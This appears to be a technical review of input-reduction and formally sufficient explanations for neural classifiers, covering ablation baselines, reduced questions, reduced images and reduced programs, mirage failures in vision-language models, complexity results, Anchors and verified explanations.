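In some networks, including ResNet-50, each label's score is a weighted sum over the feature maps, which Khadka and colleagues describe as non-interacting. For such networks, DD-CAM tests each map only once and leaves it out if the label stays the same. They write that this single pass gives the same 1-minimality guarantee as the full algorithm.

Some maps can lower a label's score relative to the alternatives. Suppose a network chooses between *cat* and *dog*. With every map masked, *cat* scores 1 point below *dog*. Maps A and B each raise *cat*'s score relative to *dog*'s by 3 points, and map C lowers it by 4.

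| Map tested | *Cat*'s lead without it | Label | One-pass result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | cat | – |
| A | −2 | dog | keeps A |
| B | −2 | dog | keeps B |
| C | 5 | cat | leaves C out |

The pass ends with A and B, but once C is gone, either is enough alone, because *cat* still leads by 2 points. The maps add independently to the scores, but whether one is needed for the label depends on which others are present. The shortcut is safe if the test is monotone, for example if no map counts against the label. Otherwise, repeating the pass until it removes nothing restores the guarantee, usually with little extra computation.

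### Is zero neutral inside a model?

Khadka and colleagues accept that it is hard to find a neutral replacement value for pixels, but call zero a "natural reference value" for internal units because it represents the absence of activation. This is most plausible for networks like the one in the *cat* example, where zeroing a map removes exactly its contribution to the sum and can't distort the computation in a later layer.

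But zero activation may itself be unusual. Suppose map A has the same activation on every image, so it carries no information about this one, yet zeroing it changes the label to *dog*. Replacing it with its average activation would change nothing. So zeroing can make DD-CAM keep a map that is equally active on every image.

There is more reason for doubt when later layers process the unit. The evidence comes from several studies that compared replacements for internal components of language models. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that a zero can be highly unusual and send a strong signal, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two effects of a replacement: it deletes information about the input, and it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing.

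One way to reduce spoofing is to replace a component's output with the constant that least damages the model's predictions. This constant, like zero, carries no information about the particular input, so any extra damage from zero must be due to spoofing. In GPT-2-small, on a task about completing sentences with the right name, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, and 33% as much as replacing the output with its average value. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing.

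The choice of replacement value also changes the size of the result. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needs more components to keep performing well when the removed components are set to zero than when they are set to their average values.

Vision transformers raise two further problems. A zeroed patch token still takes part in the model's attention calculation, which distributes weight among all the tokens, so zeroing a token differs from dropping it, which is what Jain and colleagues do. DD-CAM also always keeps an extra token that the model uses to produce the label. By the last block, this token has had many chances to collect information from every patch, including those that DD-CAM later masks, so the label may survive with few patches or none. Masking every patch would show how often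 this happens, but Khadka and colleagues report no such test.

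## What reduced inputs have shown about classifiers

A reduced input often looks like nonsense to people, yet the model gives the same answer as before with about the same confidence. Researchers have found this with questions, photographs and computer programs, but they disagree about what it means. The models may rely on clues that have little to do with their task, or the reduced inputs may be so unlike the training data that the models' answers are poor evidence of how they treat normal inputs.

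### Questions cut to a word or two

The best-known experiments on text date from 2018 and used small networks, each built for one task. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, expected that removing the unimportant words would leave the important ones. They measure a word's importance by how much confidence the model loses without it:

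importance of a word = f(whole input) − f(input without the word)

Here f is the model's confidence in its original answer. To save time, the reducer estimates the importance of all the words at once from a gradient. It deletes the least important word, recalculates, and repeats as long as the answer stays the same. To get shorter results, it uses beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once and, in each, tries deleting each of up to five of the least important words separately. Once only four words are left, it tries deleting only the least important one, so the result may not be 1-minimal.

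The experiments used three tasks. In SQuAD, the model searches a paragraph for the answer to a question. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first one, contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a photograph. The reducer shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV invests in a lighting system, and Tesla spends the money on his Colorado Springs experiments instead. The reducer cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the reducer left 2.27 words in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA.

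Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, and gave the originals to one group of people and the reduced versions to another. The table shows how often people were right, in percent, except that the SQuAD score gives partial credit. The last column comes from a later experiment in which they retrained the models.

| Task | Original | Reduced | Reduced, after retraining |
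|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, second sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

People also chose between the reduced input and one of the same length made by deleting words at random. They preferred the reduced input between 42% and 62% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

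The reduced inputs still carry some information, though. Averaged over the three SNLI answers, people's accuracy fell from 69% to 47%, which is still above the 33% expected from guessing. The SQuAD model also had to select a passage from the paragraph, because it could not leave a question unanswered. It might select the Colorado Springs experiments for an empty question too, in which case "did" contributes nothing.

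Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for high confidence in the right answer to real questions, but does not train it to have low confidence on questions that make no sense. In one example, the paragraph names the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removes *Broncos* first. Without that word, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays at about 0.9.

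They also found that the importance of the remaining words can change abruptly after a deletion. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, *advertisement* was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. A heatmap of the full question can therefore highlight sensible words that the reducer later deletes.

To make the models less sure of such fragments, Feng and colleagues trained them further on two goals:

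Σ log f(right answer | normal input) + λ Σ H(answers | reduced input)

The first sum rewards the right answer on normal inputs. H is entropy, which is highest when the model gives every answer the same probability, so the second sum rewards uncertainty on reduced inputs. λ sets the balance between the two sums. After training with this objective, accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The average reduced length rose to 4.97 words in SQuAD, 2.20 in SNLI and 2.87 in VQA, and the Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs instead had no such effect.

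As the table shows, people could answer more of the new reduced questions. The reduced inputs did improve, but this is weaker evidence about how the models process whole questions. The same reducer produced both the training examples and the test inputs, so the models may simply have learned to be less confident on very short questions.

### Photographs cut to a few dozen pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 photographs in ten categories, and SIS, the reducer that starts by masking the pixels whose loss lowers confidence least. On average, their networks needed less than 5% of the pixels to stay 99% confident. They then kept 5% of the pixels in every photograph, about 51, and masked the rest. The table gives the accuracy of three common convolutional networks, in percent.

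| Training photographs | Test photographs | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole | whole | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| whole | 5% chosen by SIS | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| whole | 5% at random | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 5% chosen by SIS | 5% chosen by SIS | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| 5% at random | 5% at random | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The networks trained on whole photographs classified the chosen pixels almost as accurately as the full picture, and were slightly more confident on the pixels. Four people who sorted 100 of these masked photographs got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for whole ones. Guessing would give 10%. The people may have done a little better than that by using colour, since blue suggests sky and therefore an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

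On the larger ImageNet photographs, the network Inception v3 needed 9% of the pixels on average to stay 90% confident. Many of those pixels were outside the object. For a pizza they followed the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Bamboo often appears with pandas in photographs, but a network that depends on it may fail to recognise a panda in a bare enclosure.

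Carter and colleagues tested whether the chosen pixels carry real information about the categories or just exploit one network's overconfidence. They trained new networks on only the chosen pixels and tested them on the chosen pixels of new photographs. These networks were about as accurate as those trained on whole photographs, as the fourth row of the table shows. With 10% of the pixels of ImageNet photographs, a new Inception v3 reached 71.4%, compared with about 77% for the original. They conclude that the photographs contain patterns that predict the category but mean nothing to people, and that training only for accuracy does not stop a network from using them.

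As remedies, they tried averaging the outputs of several networks and input dropout, which blanks out a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. Input dropout lowered ResNet20's accuracy on normal photographs from 92.5% to 91.0%, but raised it from 69.4% to 75.5% on photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. Training a network to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to fool it, did not remove the problem.

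Both remedies made the sufficient sets larger. Carter and colleagues count this as progress because people recognised more of the photographs when they saw more pixels. But a group of networks may need more pixels simply because several networks that use different clues have to give the same answer, so larger sets don't show that any of those clues makes more sense.

The size of a sufficient set is also an unreliable measure. In Carter and colleagues' experiments, misclassified photographs had smaller sets than correctly classified ones, which suggested that a small set could signal an error. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) found the opposite on ImageNet with 15 newer and older networks. Sufficient sets for misclassified images covered about 2.6 percentage points more of the image. Their reducer ranks pixels by how often they appear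 in masked images that still receive the original label, then adds pixels in that order until the network gives that label again.

The two studies also disagree about Inception v3. Kelly and colleagues report that it needs 24% of the image, compared with 9% in the other study, even though their test requires only the same label, with no minimum confidence. A looser test should need fewer pixels, so much of the gap probably comes from the search methods, neither of which guarantees the smallest set. Size still varies widely between networks when the search is the same. In Kelly and colleagues' comparison, EVA Giant, a vision transformer with a billion parameters, needed only 5.4% of the image.

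### Programs that have lost their bug

With questions and photographs, people have to judge whether a fragment still supports the answer. With programs, software can sometimes check. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, studied models that label a piece of C or C++ code as vulnerable or safe. They took programs that a model had correctly labelled vulnerable and ran ddmin on the tokens. A candidate had to meet three conditions:

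- It compiles.
- The model still labels it vulnerable.
- It contains either the original bug or no bug at all.

The last condition guards against slippage, because a new bug introduced by the reducer would make the model's prediction correct. When ddmin stops, the static analyser Infer checks whether the original bug is still there. For programs where Infer's report doesn't match the recorded bug, Suneja and colleagues compare the lines of code instead.

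One of their programs copies 11 characters into a space meant for 10, which can overwrite other data. The reducer deleted the copying statement and left an empty loop. The model still labelled the program vulnerable, although nothing was left that could overflow.

Their measure of this failure builds on recall, the share of vulnerable programs that a model detects. Signal-aware recall counts a detection only if the bug survives the reduction:

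signal-aware recall = detected programs whose reduced version keeps the bug / all vulnerable programs

If a model detects 95 of 100 vulnerable programs and 58 of those 95 still contain the bug after reduction, its recall is 95% and its signal-aware recall is 58%. Suneja and colleagues tested three kinds of network, which treat code as an image, a sequence or a graph. The percentage ranges cover all three.

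| Programs | Accuracy | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (generated) | 97.5–99.6 | 95.4–99.7 | 58.4–62.7 |
| Juliet (written to test analysers) | 97.9–99.6 | 98.6–99.9 | 76.0–77.0 |
| real code from GitHub | 57.1–60.0 | 54.9–69.8 | 46.2–60.8 |

The gap is largest on the artificial programs, where the models look nearly perfect. On real code they detect far fewer bugs, but a larger share of their detections pass the check. Artificial programs are more alike, so they probably contain more accidental patterns that a model can learn.

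The measure is biased in the models' favour. If the reducer can't shorten a program at all, the bug is still there and the detection counts. The reducer couldn't shorten about 14% of the Juliet programs that the image-style network detected, mostly because they needed Windows files that the researchers' Linux computer didn't have. Even when one reduction kept the bug, another reduction of the same program might have lost it.

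Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, used ddmin on models that do other programming tasks. In method naming, the model predicts a Java method's name from its body. For each program, ddmin tried an average of about 350 shortened versions. About 37 of them parsed, which these models require, and between 33 and 34 kept the prediction. The predicted name therefore survived in about nine out of ten of the versions that parsed.

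One method sets up a screen in an Android app, and the model correctly predicts the method's name, `onCreate`. The reducer removed every sign of Android and left only one call in the body, `s.onCreate();`. During the reduction, the model's confidence fell to 0.46, rose to 0.86, and ended at 0.79.

The remaining text looks broken, but it contains a good clue. The original call is `super.onCreate`, and Java programmers usually make such a call from a method with the same name, so a developer might well guess the name from this line. The developer would notice the word `super`, which makes the call informative, but the model apparently doesn't need it.

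Rabin and colleagues saw something similar in a second task, finding a variable used by mistake. One program used `mtime` where it should have used `name`. After reduction, one network needed the call that passes `mtime` to a function expecting a name. Another needed the later line that gives `mtime` its first value. Both are real signs of the mistake, so although Rabin and colleagues call the models' clues shortcuts, they say the clues capture meaningful patterns. They worry that the models seem insensitive to the rest of the program. Across the two networks, the reducer could remove around 90% of the tokens it was allowed to delete.

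A single reduced program can also show only some of the clues a model uses. When researchers reduced a method called `main` by removing whole syntax-tree nodes, they were left with a header with a parameter called `args`, which is typical of `main` in Java. When they removed single characters instead, they were left with a call to something named `Main` in the body. The model could use either clue, and which one the researchers saw depended on whether they removed nodes or characters.

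### Do inputs unlike the training data count?

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the fullest version of the objection that reduced inputs are a poor guide to a model's normal behaviour because they differ from its training data. A model trained on whole questions has had no training on "did" as a question, and a network trained on whole photographs has had none on photographs that are 95% blank.

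They first argue that if a trained model changes its answer after certain words are replaced, the replacement is clearly the cause. They therefore reject a simpler version of the objection, which holds that nobody can tell whether the model is reacting to the missing information or to the strangeness of the input. A model trained on such shortened inputs, they add, would be a different model.

They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike any of that data, the model's answer may depend instead on the random numbers that training started from, or on technical settings. Suppose someone trains a model to label single words positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask marker. Each measurement compares the model's answer for the word with its answer for the marker, but no training example included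 the marker.

Carter and colleagues' results give this argument some support. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel sets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random start, classified the same sets with 25.8% accuracy. If the sets reflected only patterns in the training photographs, the second network should have done much better. Text reductions transferred better between networks. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI sentences to a different network, it gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. SNLI is known to contain clues in the second sentence that let a model do the task without the first, so the two networks may well have learned the same clues.

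Carter and colleagues' main reply is the retraining test. New networks learned the categories from the chosen pixels and applied them to new photographs, so the pixels can't be meaningless noise. But SIS chooses the pixels by consulting a network that has seen the whole photograph, so their positions can reveal that network's answer. If SIS always kept pixels at the top for cats and at the bottom for dogs, a new network could tell cats from dogs without using colour. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask can leak the category, and that a retrained classifier can reach high accuracy from it.

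The new networks' accuracy is very close to that of the originals. This could be because they were reading the original answer from the mask or because the pixels were informative, and the result can't separate the two. The randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem because their positions don't depend on the category. Networks trained on them reached 50–54% accuracy, five times the rate of guessing. This is good evidence that a few scattered pixels carry real information, but not that they carry nearly all of it.

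Tests that involve retraining also examine a new network rather than the original. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) points out that such tests assume both networks learn the same features. The new network may be able to use information that the original did not use on whole photographs.

The reply is stronger for vulnerability detectors, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the training data. A program without a bug is safe however odd it looks, so a detector that labels it vulnerable is wrong. Developers also expect a detector to work on any code that compiles. The reply is weaker for Rabin and colleagues' programs, because they only have to parse and because a method that contains only `s.onCreate();` has no correct name.

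Even so, the detectors' mistakes don't prove that they ignore the bug in the full program. A detector might respond to the bug and, separately, to a harmless pattern that often accompanies it. The reducer may then delete the bug and keep the pattern, because either one is enough to produce the verdict. A more direct test is to fix only the bug and check whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the detector was not using the bug to tell the buggy and fixed versions apart.

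The Broncos question suggests a similar test for text, which is to replace *Broncos* with the other team's name. The new question would have a different answer, and it would be ordinary English, so the model's confidence could not be put down to strange input. Strangeness is already a less convincing explanation for this question than for "did", because the model stayed confident after only one word was removed, when the question was still close to normal English.

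Hase and colleagues propose training on shortened texts so that they are no longer unlike the training data. For every training text, they add a copy with most of the words removed and the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much more stable on shortened texts. Feng and colleagues also trained on shortened inputs, but they trained the models to be uncertain about them instead of predicting the original label. The right response surely depends on the fragment. *Superb* is decent evidence that a review is positive, while *did* is no evidence of what Tesla bought. Training on random fragments with their true labels lets the model learn this difference from the data, whereas rewarding uncertainty on every reduced input doesn't. With either method, the resulting explanation describes the retrained model, not the original.

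### What current models do with missing input

Newer studies mostly remove a fixed part of the input instead of searching for the shortest input, so they show how a current model responds when essential information is missing, but not whether it would still answer "did".

In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) shortened questions for eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by deleting whole classes of words. The mildest filter removed words such as *the*, *of* and *and*, while stricter ones kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, or only nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell as the filters became stricter, in some cases to below 10%. Many shortened questions evidently no longer get correct answers, and a reducer finds the exceptions by trying one candidate after another. Adeyemi and colleagues counted correct answers, so their results don't show how confident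 the models were when they were wrong.

Models that take both images and text often answer confidently when the image is missing, a failure that researchers call a mirage. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) report mirage rates between 57% and 75% for 14 such models. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini, on standard image benchmarks with the images removed. In every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. A model that scored 80% with images must therefore have scored more than 40% without them. Lucky guesses may explain part of the accuracy without images on multiple-choice questions.

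*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) builds on the idea behind Feng and colleagues' remedy. During training, the model sees each question separately with the correct image, a blank image and two wrong images, and learns to decline unless the image is correct. This eliminated confident answers to blank images. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the same kind as the correct one, such as another patient's scan. After training, the model also sometimes declined when the image was correct.

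A model that can answer without the essential input isn't always relying on a bad clue. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) also found, across 27 models, that large models use information in the options when they can reason after seeing them.

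Balepur and colleagues then read the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. The models often tried to work out the missing question. On the science set, their guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% when they answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer and some models may have seen the questions in training. If the evidence holds, people's ability to make sense of a fragment is a poor test of whether it is meaningful.

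Other answers relied on shallow clues. For a question about a chemical reaction that gives off heat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the choices *car engine*, *refrigerator*, *frying pan* and *glass bottle*, without the question. It correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

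## Sufficient explanations with guarantees, and what they cost to compute

A reducer that cuts a review to *superb* has checked the classifier's answer on only one shortened text. Some researchers use a stricter standard, under which a set of features (units such as pixels, words or table columns) is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same for every value of the other features. A set that meets this standard supports a provable statement about the model, but the proofs take so much computation that researchers have obtained them only for small models.

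### Every value instead of one replacement

Let f be the model, x the input and S a set of features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define two kinds of set:

- S is a **sufficient reason** if f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z.
- S is a **contrastive reason** if f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x) for at least one z.

The input (x_S; z_rest) takes the features in S from x and the rest from another input, z. S is a sufficient reason if keeping its features at their values in x guarantees the prediction, whatever z is. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed so that the prediction changes.

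Take the function "x1 or (x2 and x3)", where each feature is 0 or 1. At the input (1, 1, 1) it returns 1.

| Features kept | Values of the others that give 0 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | for example, all three at 0 | no |
| x2 | x1 = 0, x3 = 0 | no |
| x3 | x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | no |
| x1 | none | yes |
| x2, x3 | none | yes |

Both {x1} and {x2, x3} are subset-minimal, but {x1} is the smallest. The subset-minimal contrastive sets are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, because the result becomes 0 only if x1 changes together with at least one of the other two.

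A reducer that masks features with a single value may get a different answer. If it masks with 1, it removes all three features, because the masked input is the same as the original. Masking with 0 works here because 0 is the worst value for every feature. In most neural networks, no single value is the worst in every combination.

### Why one pass is enough

Sufficiency in this strict sense is monotone, meaning that adding features to a sufficient set S leaves it sufficient. Every input that agrees with x on S gets the same prediction as x, and the inputs that also agree with x on the added features are among them.

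A reducer can therefore find a subset-minimal set in one pass. It starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time, that is, to let each take any value. For each feature it makes one verification query, and a solver either proves that no values of the freed features change the prediction or returns a counterexample. If freeing a feature fails once, it will fail again later, when more features are free, so the reducer never has to retry a feature.

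| Order | Queries and results | Set found |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | free x1: holds; also x2: fails; also x3: fails | x2, x3 |
| x3, x2, x1 | free x3: holds; also x2: holds; also x1: fails | x1 |

Both runs take three queries and end on a subset-minimal set, but the order decides which one.

In ordinary reduction, adding a unit to a passing set can make the test fail, because each test looks at a single input. Suppose a program reports whether two switches match, and both are set to 1. A reducer masks switches by setting them to 0 and requires the answer "match". The test passes with both switches masked but fails when one of them is restored. Under the strict definition, both switches must stay, because changing either one alone changes the answer.

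A verification query takes far more computation than an ordinary test. If 20 yes-or-no features are free to vary, the query covers 1,048,576 inputs. A solver can often avoid checking them one by one, but it has to rule out a counterexample among all of them.

### Sufficient and contrastive sets determine each other

A set S of features is contrastive exactly when the features outside S are not sufficient. Every sufficient set therefore shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise, the sufficient set would lie entirely outside the contrastive set. Since adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, the features outside the contrastive set would then be sufficient, which contradicts the definition.

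The converse also holds. If a set shares a feature with every contrastive set, it must be sufficient, because otherwise the features outside it would form a contrastive set that it misses. A set that shares a member with each set in a collection is called a hitting set. The subset-minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the reverse is true as well. In the example:

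| Kind | Subset-minimal sets | Minimal hitting sets of these |
|---|---|---|
| sufficient | {x1} and {x2, x3} | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} |
| contrastive | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} | {x1} and {x2, x3} |

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) credits this duality for machine-learning models to Ignatiev and colleagues (2020). According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), their proof builds on earlier work by Reiter. The 2022 paper also states that a feature belongs to some subset-minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some subset-minimal contrastive set.

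The duality also gives a way to find the smallest sufficient set. Suppose a program first tests the empty set in the example, and the solver's counterexample changes x1 and x2. Any sufficient set must then contain x1 or x2. The program tries {x2}, and the next counterexample changes x1 and x3. Only x1 is in both counterexamples, so the program tries {x1} and finds that it is sufficient. It is the smallest sufficient set because no smaller set contains a feature from each counterexample.

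Finding a smallest hitting set is itself hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation software can find one in practice, often faster than a direct search for the smallest sufficient set.

### How hard the search is

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how much computation these questions require for three kinds of model with yes-or-no features. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches an output. A perceptron adds up weighted features and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. The neural networks they studied have several layers of such sums.

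| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most *k* features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most *k* features change the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but a polynomial method for finding them exists only if P = NP, which most researchers doubt. For a coNP-complete problem, "no" answers are easy to check, as when one counterexample proves that a set is not sufficient.

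A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably have no polynomial-time solution even with an instant solver for NP-complete problems. Here, the problem is to decide whether there is some set of features for which the prediction holds at every value of the other features.

The smallest sufficient set is easy to find for a perceptron because each feature has a separate effect on the total. The example function is a perceptron that outputs 1 if 5x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 is at least 4. At (1, 1, 1) the total is 9. Freeing x2 and x3 can lower it to 5, which is still above the threshold, but freeing x1 as well can lower it to 0. Keeping the features with the largest effects therefore gives the smallest set, {x1}.

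In a decision tree, a program can check whether a set of features is sufficient by following every branch that agrees with the fixed features and comparing the answers at the leaves. Running this check once per feature gives a subset-minimal sufficient set in polynomial time. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that all the subset-minimal contrastive sets of a tree can also be listed in polynomial time. The only hard step left in finding a smallest sufficient set is choosing the fewest features that include at least one from each contrastive set.

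These results describe the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and a particular network may be much easier.

### Settling for a high probability

Strict sufficient sets can be too large to be useful. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) calls them too restrictive and usually too big in practice. A common relaxation draws the other features at random and requires the prediction to hold with a probability of at least δ:

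Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

When δ = 1 and every input has nonzero probability, this is the strict definition. With δ = 0.75 and all inputs equally likely, {x2} is enough in the example, because three of the four inputs with x2 = 1 give the result 1.

Below 1, monotonicity fails. Suppose a machine runs when its switch is on, unless exactly one of its two dials is at zero. Each dial has three positions. The switch is now on, both dials are at zero, and the machine runs. If all settings are equally likely, the probabilities are:

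| Features kept | Probability that the machine runs |
|---|---|
| switch and both dials | 1 |
| both dials | 0.50 |
| switch and one dial | 0.33 |
| switch | 0.56 |
| none | 0.28 |

With δ = 0.55, a reducer that starts with all three features can't remove any of them, even though the switch alone would pass. It would have to remove the two dials together, like a pair of brackets.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds even a subset-minimal set of this kind for every decision tree. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* shows that approximation doesn't help much either, because it is NP-hard to distinguish trees that have a very small and very reliable set from trees in which even a mildly reliable set must include almost every feature.

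In February 2026, Bassan and colleagues showed that the problem becomes tractable when the explanation concerns a model's predictions in general. Their score is the probability averaged over all inputs x, and it must be at least δ. Fixing some features groups together the inputs that agree on them, and the score is the average chance that two random members of a group get the same prediction. Adding a feature splits the groups further, which on average can't make their predictions more mixed, so the score is monotone. Fixing the machine's switch scores 0.75 averaged over all settings, and adding one dial raises this to 0.78, whereas for the single setting in the table, adding the dial lowered the probability from 0.56 to 0.33.

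With a fixed dataset, the one-at-a-time reducer finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time for any model that predicts in polynomial time, including neural networks. Finding such a set for a single prediction remains NP-hard for neural networks even with a fixed dataset, so the polynomial-time result doesn't help someone who wants to know why a bank's model rejected a particular application.

The guarantee also covers only the inputs in the dataset. If one column holds a different number in every row, fixing that column alone gives a perfect score, because each group of matching rows then contains a single row.

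### Anchors: rules with estimated precision

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), the best-known practical method for single predictions, looks for a rule under which the model almost always gives the same answer. Rather than requiring certainty, it estimates the probability of that answer by sampling. For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule is that the words *not* and *bad* are present. The method keeps these words, replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, and counts how often the answer is still *positive*. This share is the rule's precision, which must be at least 95%.

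Unlike a reducer, the method builds its rules up from nothing:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend the best rules so far by one feature each.
3. Sample variants of the input to estimate each new rule's precision, with most samples going to the rules that are hardest to rank, and keep the best ten.
4. Among the rules that reach 95% with enough statistical confidence, return the one that applies to the most inputs.

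Finding a rule takes from a few seconds to a few minutes, and the method works for any model. On three tabular datasets, covering income, repeat offences and loans, the rules' average precision on new cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across three kinds of model. The rules applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of the cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict what a model would do, or to answer "I don't know". After one explanation of the income model, students who saw an anchor were right in 100% of their predictions, compared with 68.3% for students who saw an explanation from LIME. But students who saw an anchor made predictions for only 43.1% of cases, compared with 89.2% for those who saw LIME's explanation. An anchor seems to help people mainly by showing them when it doesn't apply.

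When the model is almost undecided, an anchor can be nearly as long as the input. The income model gave one person a 0.57 probability of being in the higher bracket, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, though the input had only twelve features. An anchor this long shows that the prediction is fragile but gives little idea of what drives it.

### Proving sufficiency for neural networks

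*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) proves that its explanations are sufficient rather than estimating whether they are, but only for small changes to the input. Each freed pixel may change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for one of the three networks.

A verifier can prove that a set of features is sufficient by calculating with ranges. In one example, a small network assigns the input (0, 1, 1) to class 2. The verifier fixes the second and third features at 1, lets the first range from 0 to 1, and calculates lower and upper bounds for each neuron. The score for class 2 is between 46 and 55, and the score for class 1 is between 15 and 22. These ranges don't overlap, so the output is class 2 for every value of the first feature from 0 to 1.

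To save time, they merge neurons that behave alike and widen the ranges to allow for the error this introduces. A proof for the merged network also holds for the original. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, and the method splits some of the merged neurons again. The example uses a simplified form of merging:

| Network | Features fixed | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
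| three neurons merged | 2 and 3 | 12–28 | 31–59 | yes |
| three neurons merged | 3 | 4–28 | 17–59 | no |
| two neurons merged | 3 | 8–22 | 37–55 | yes |

Before splitting, the method looks for a counterexample in the merged network and tries it on the original network. If the counterexample changes the original network's answer too, the feature has to stay. Otherwise, the counterexample came from the merging, and the method continues with a larger network. The method starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at a time. If it runs to the end, it returns the same subset-minimal set as the ordinary one-pass reducer.

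The three image classifiers recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives average times per image, and the average number of pixels left when both methods had to stop at a time limit.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights in the network | 0.4 million | 4.2 million | 0.6 million |
| time, original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
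| time, merged networks | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| time limit | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| pixels left, original network | 409 of 784 | 449 of 1,024 | 502 of 1,024 |
| pixels left, merged networks | 204 of 784 | 308 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

Merging roughly halves the computation, but explaining one traffic sign still takes almost three hours. These networks are also tiny compared with the billion-parameter vision transformer for which Kelly and colleagues found sufficient sets by ordinary masking.

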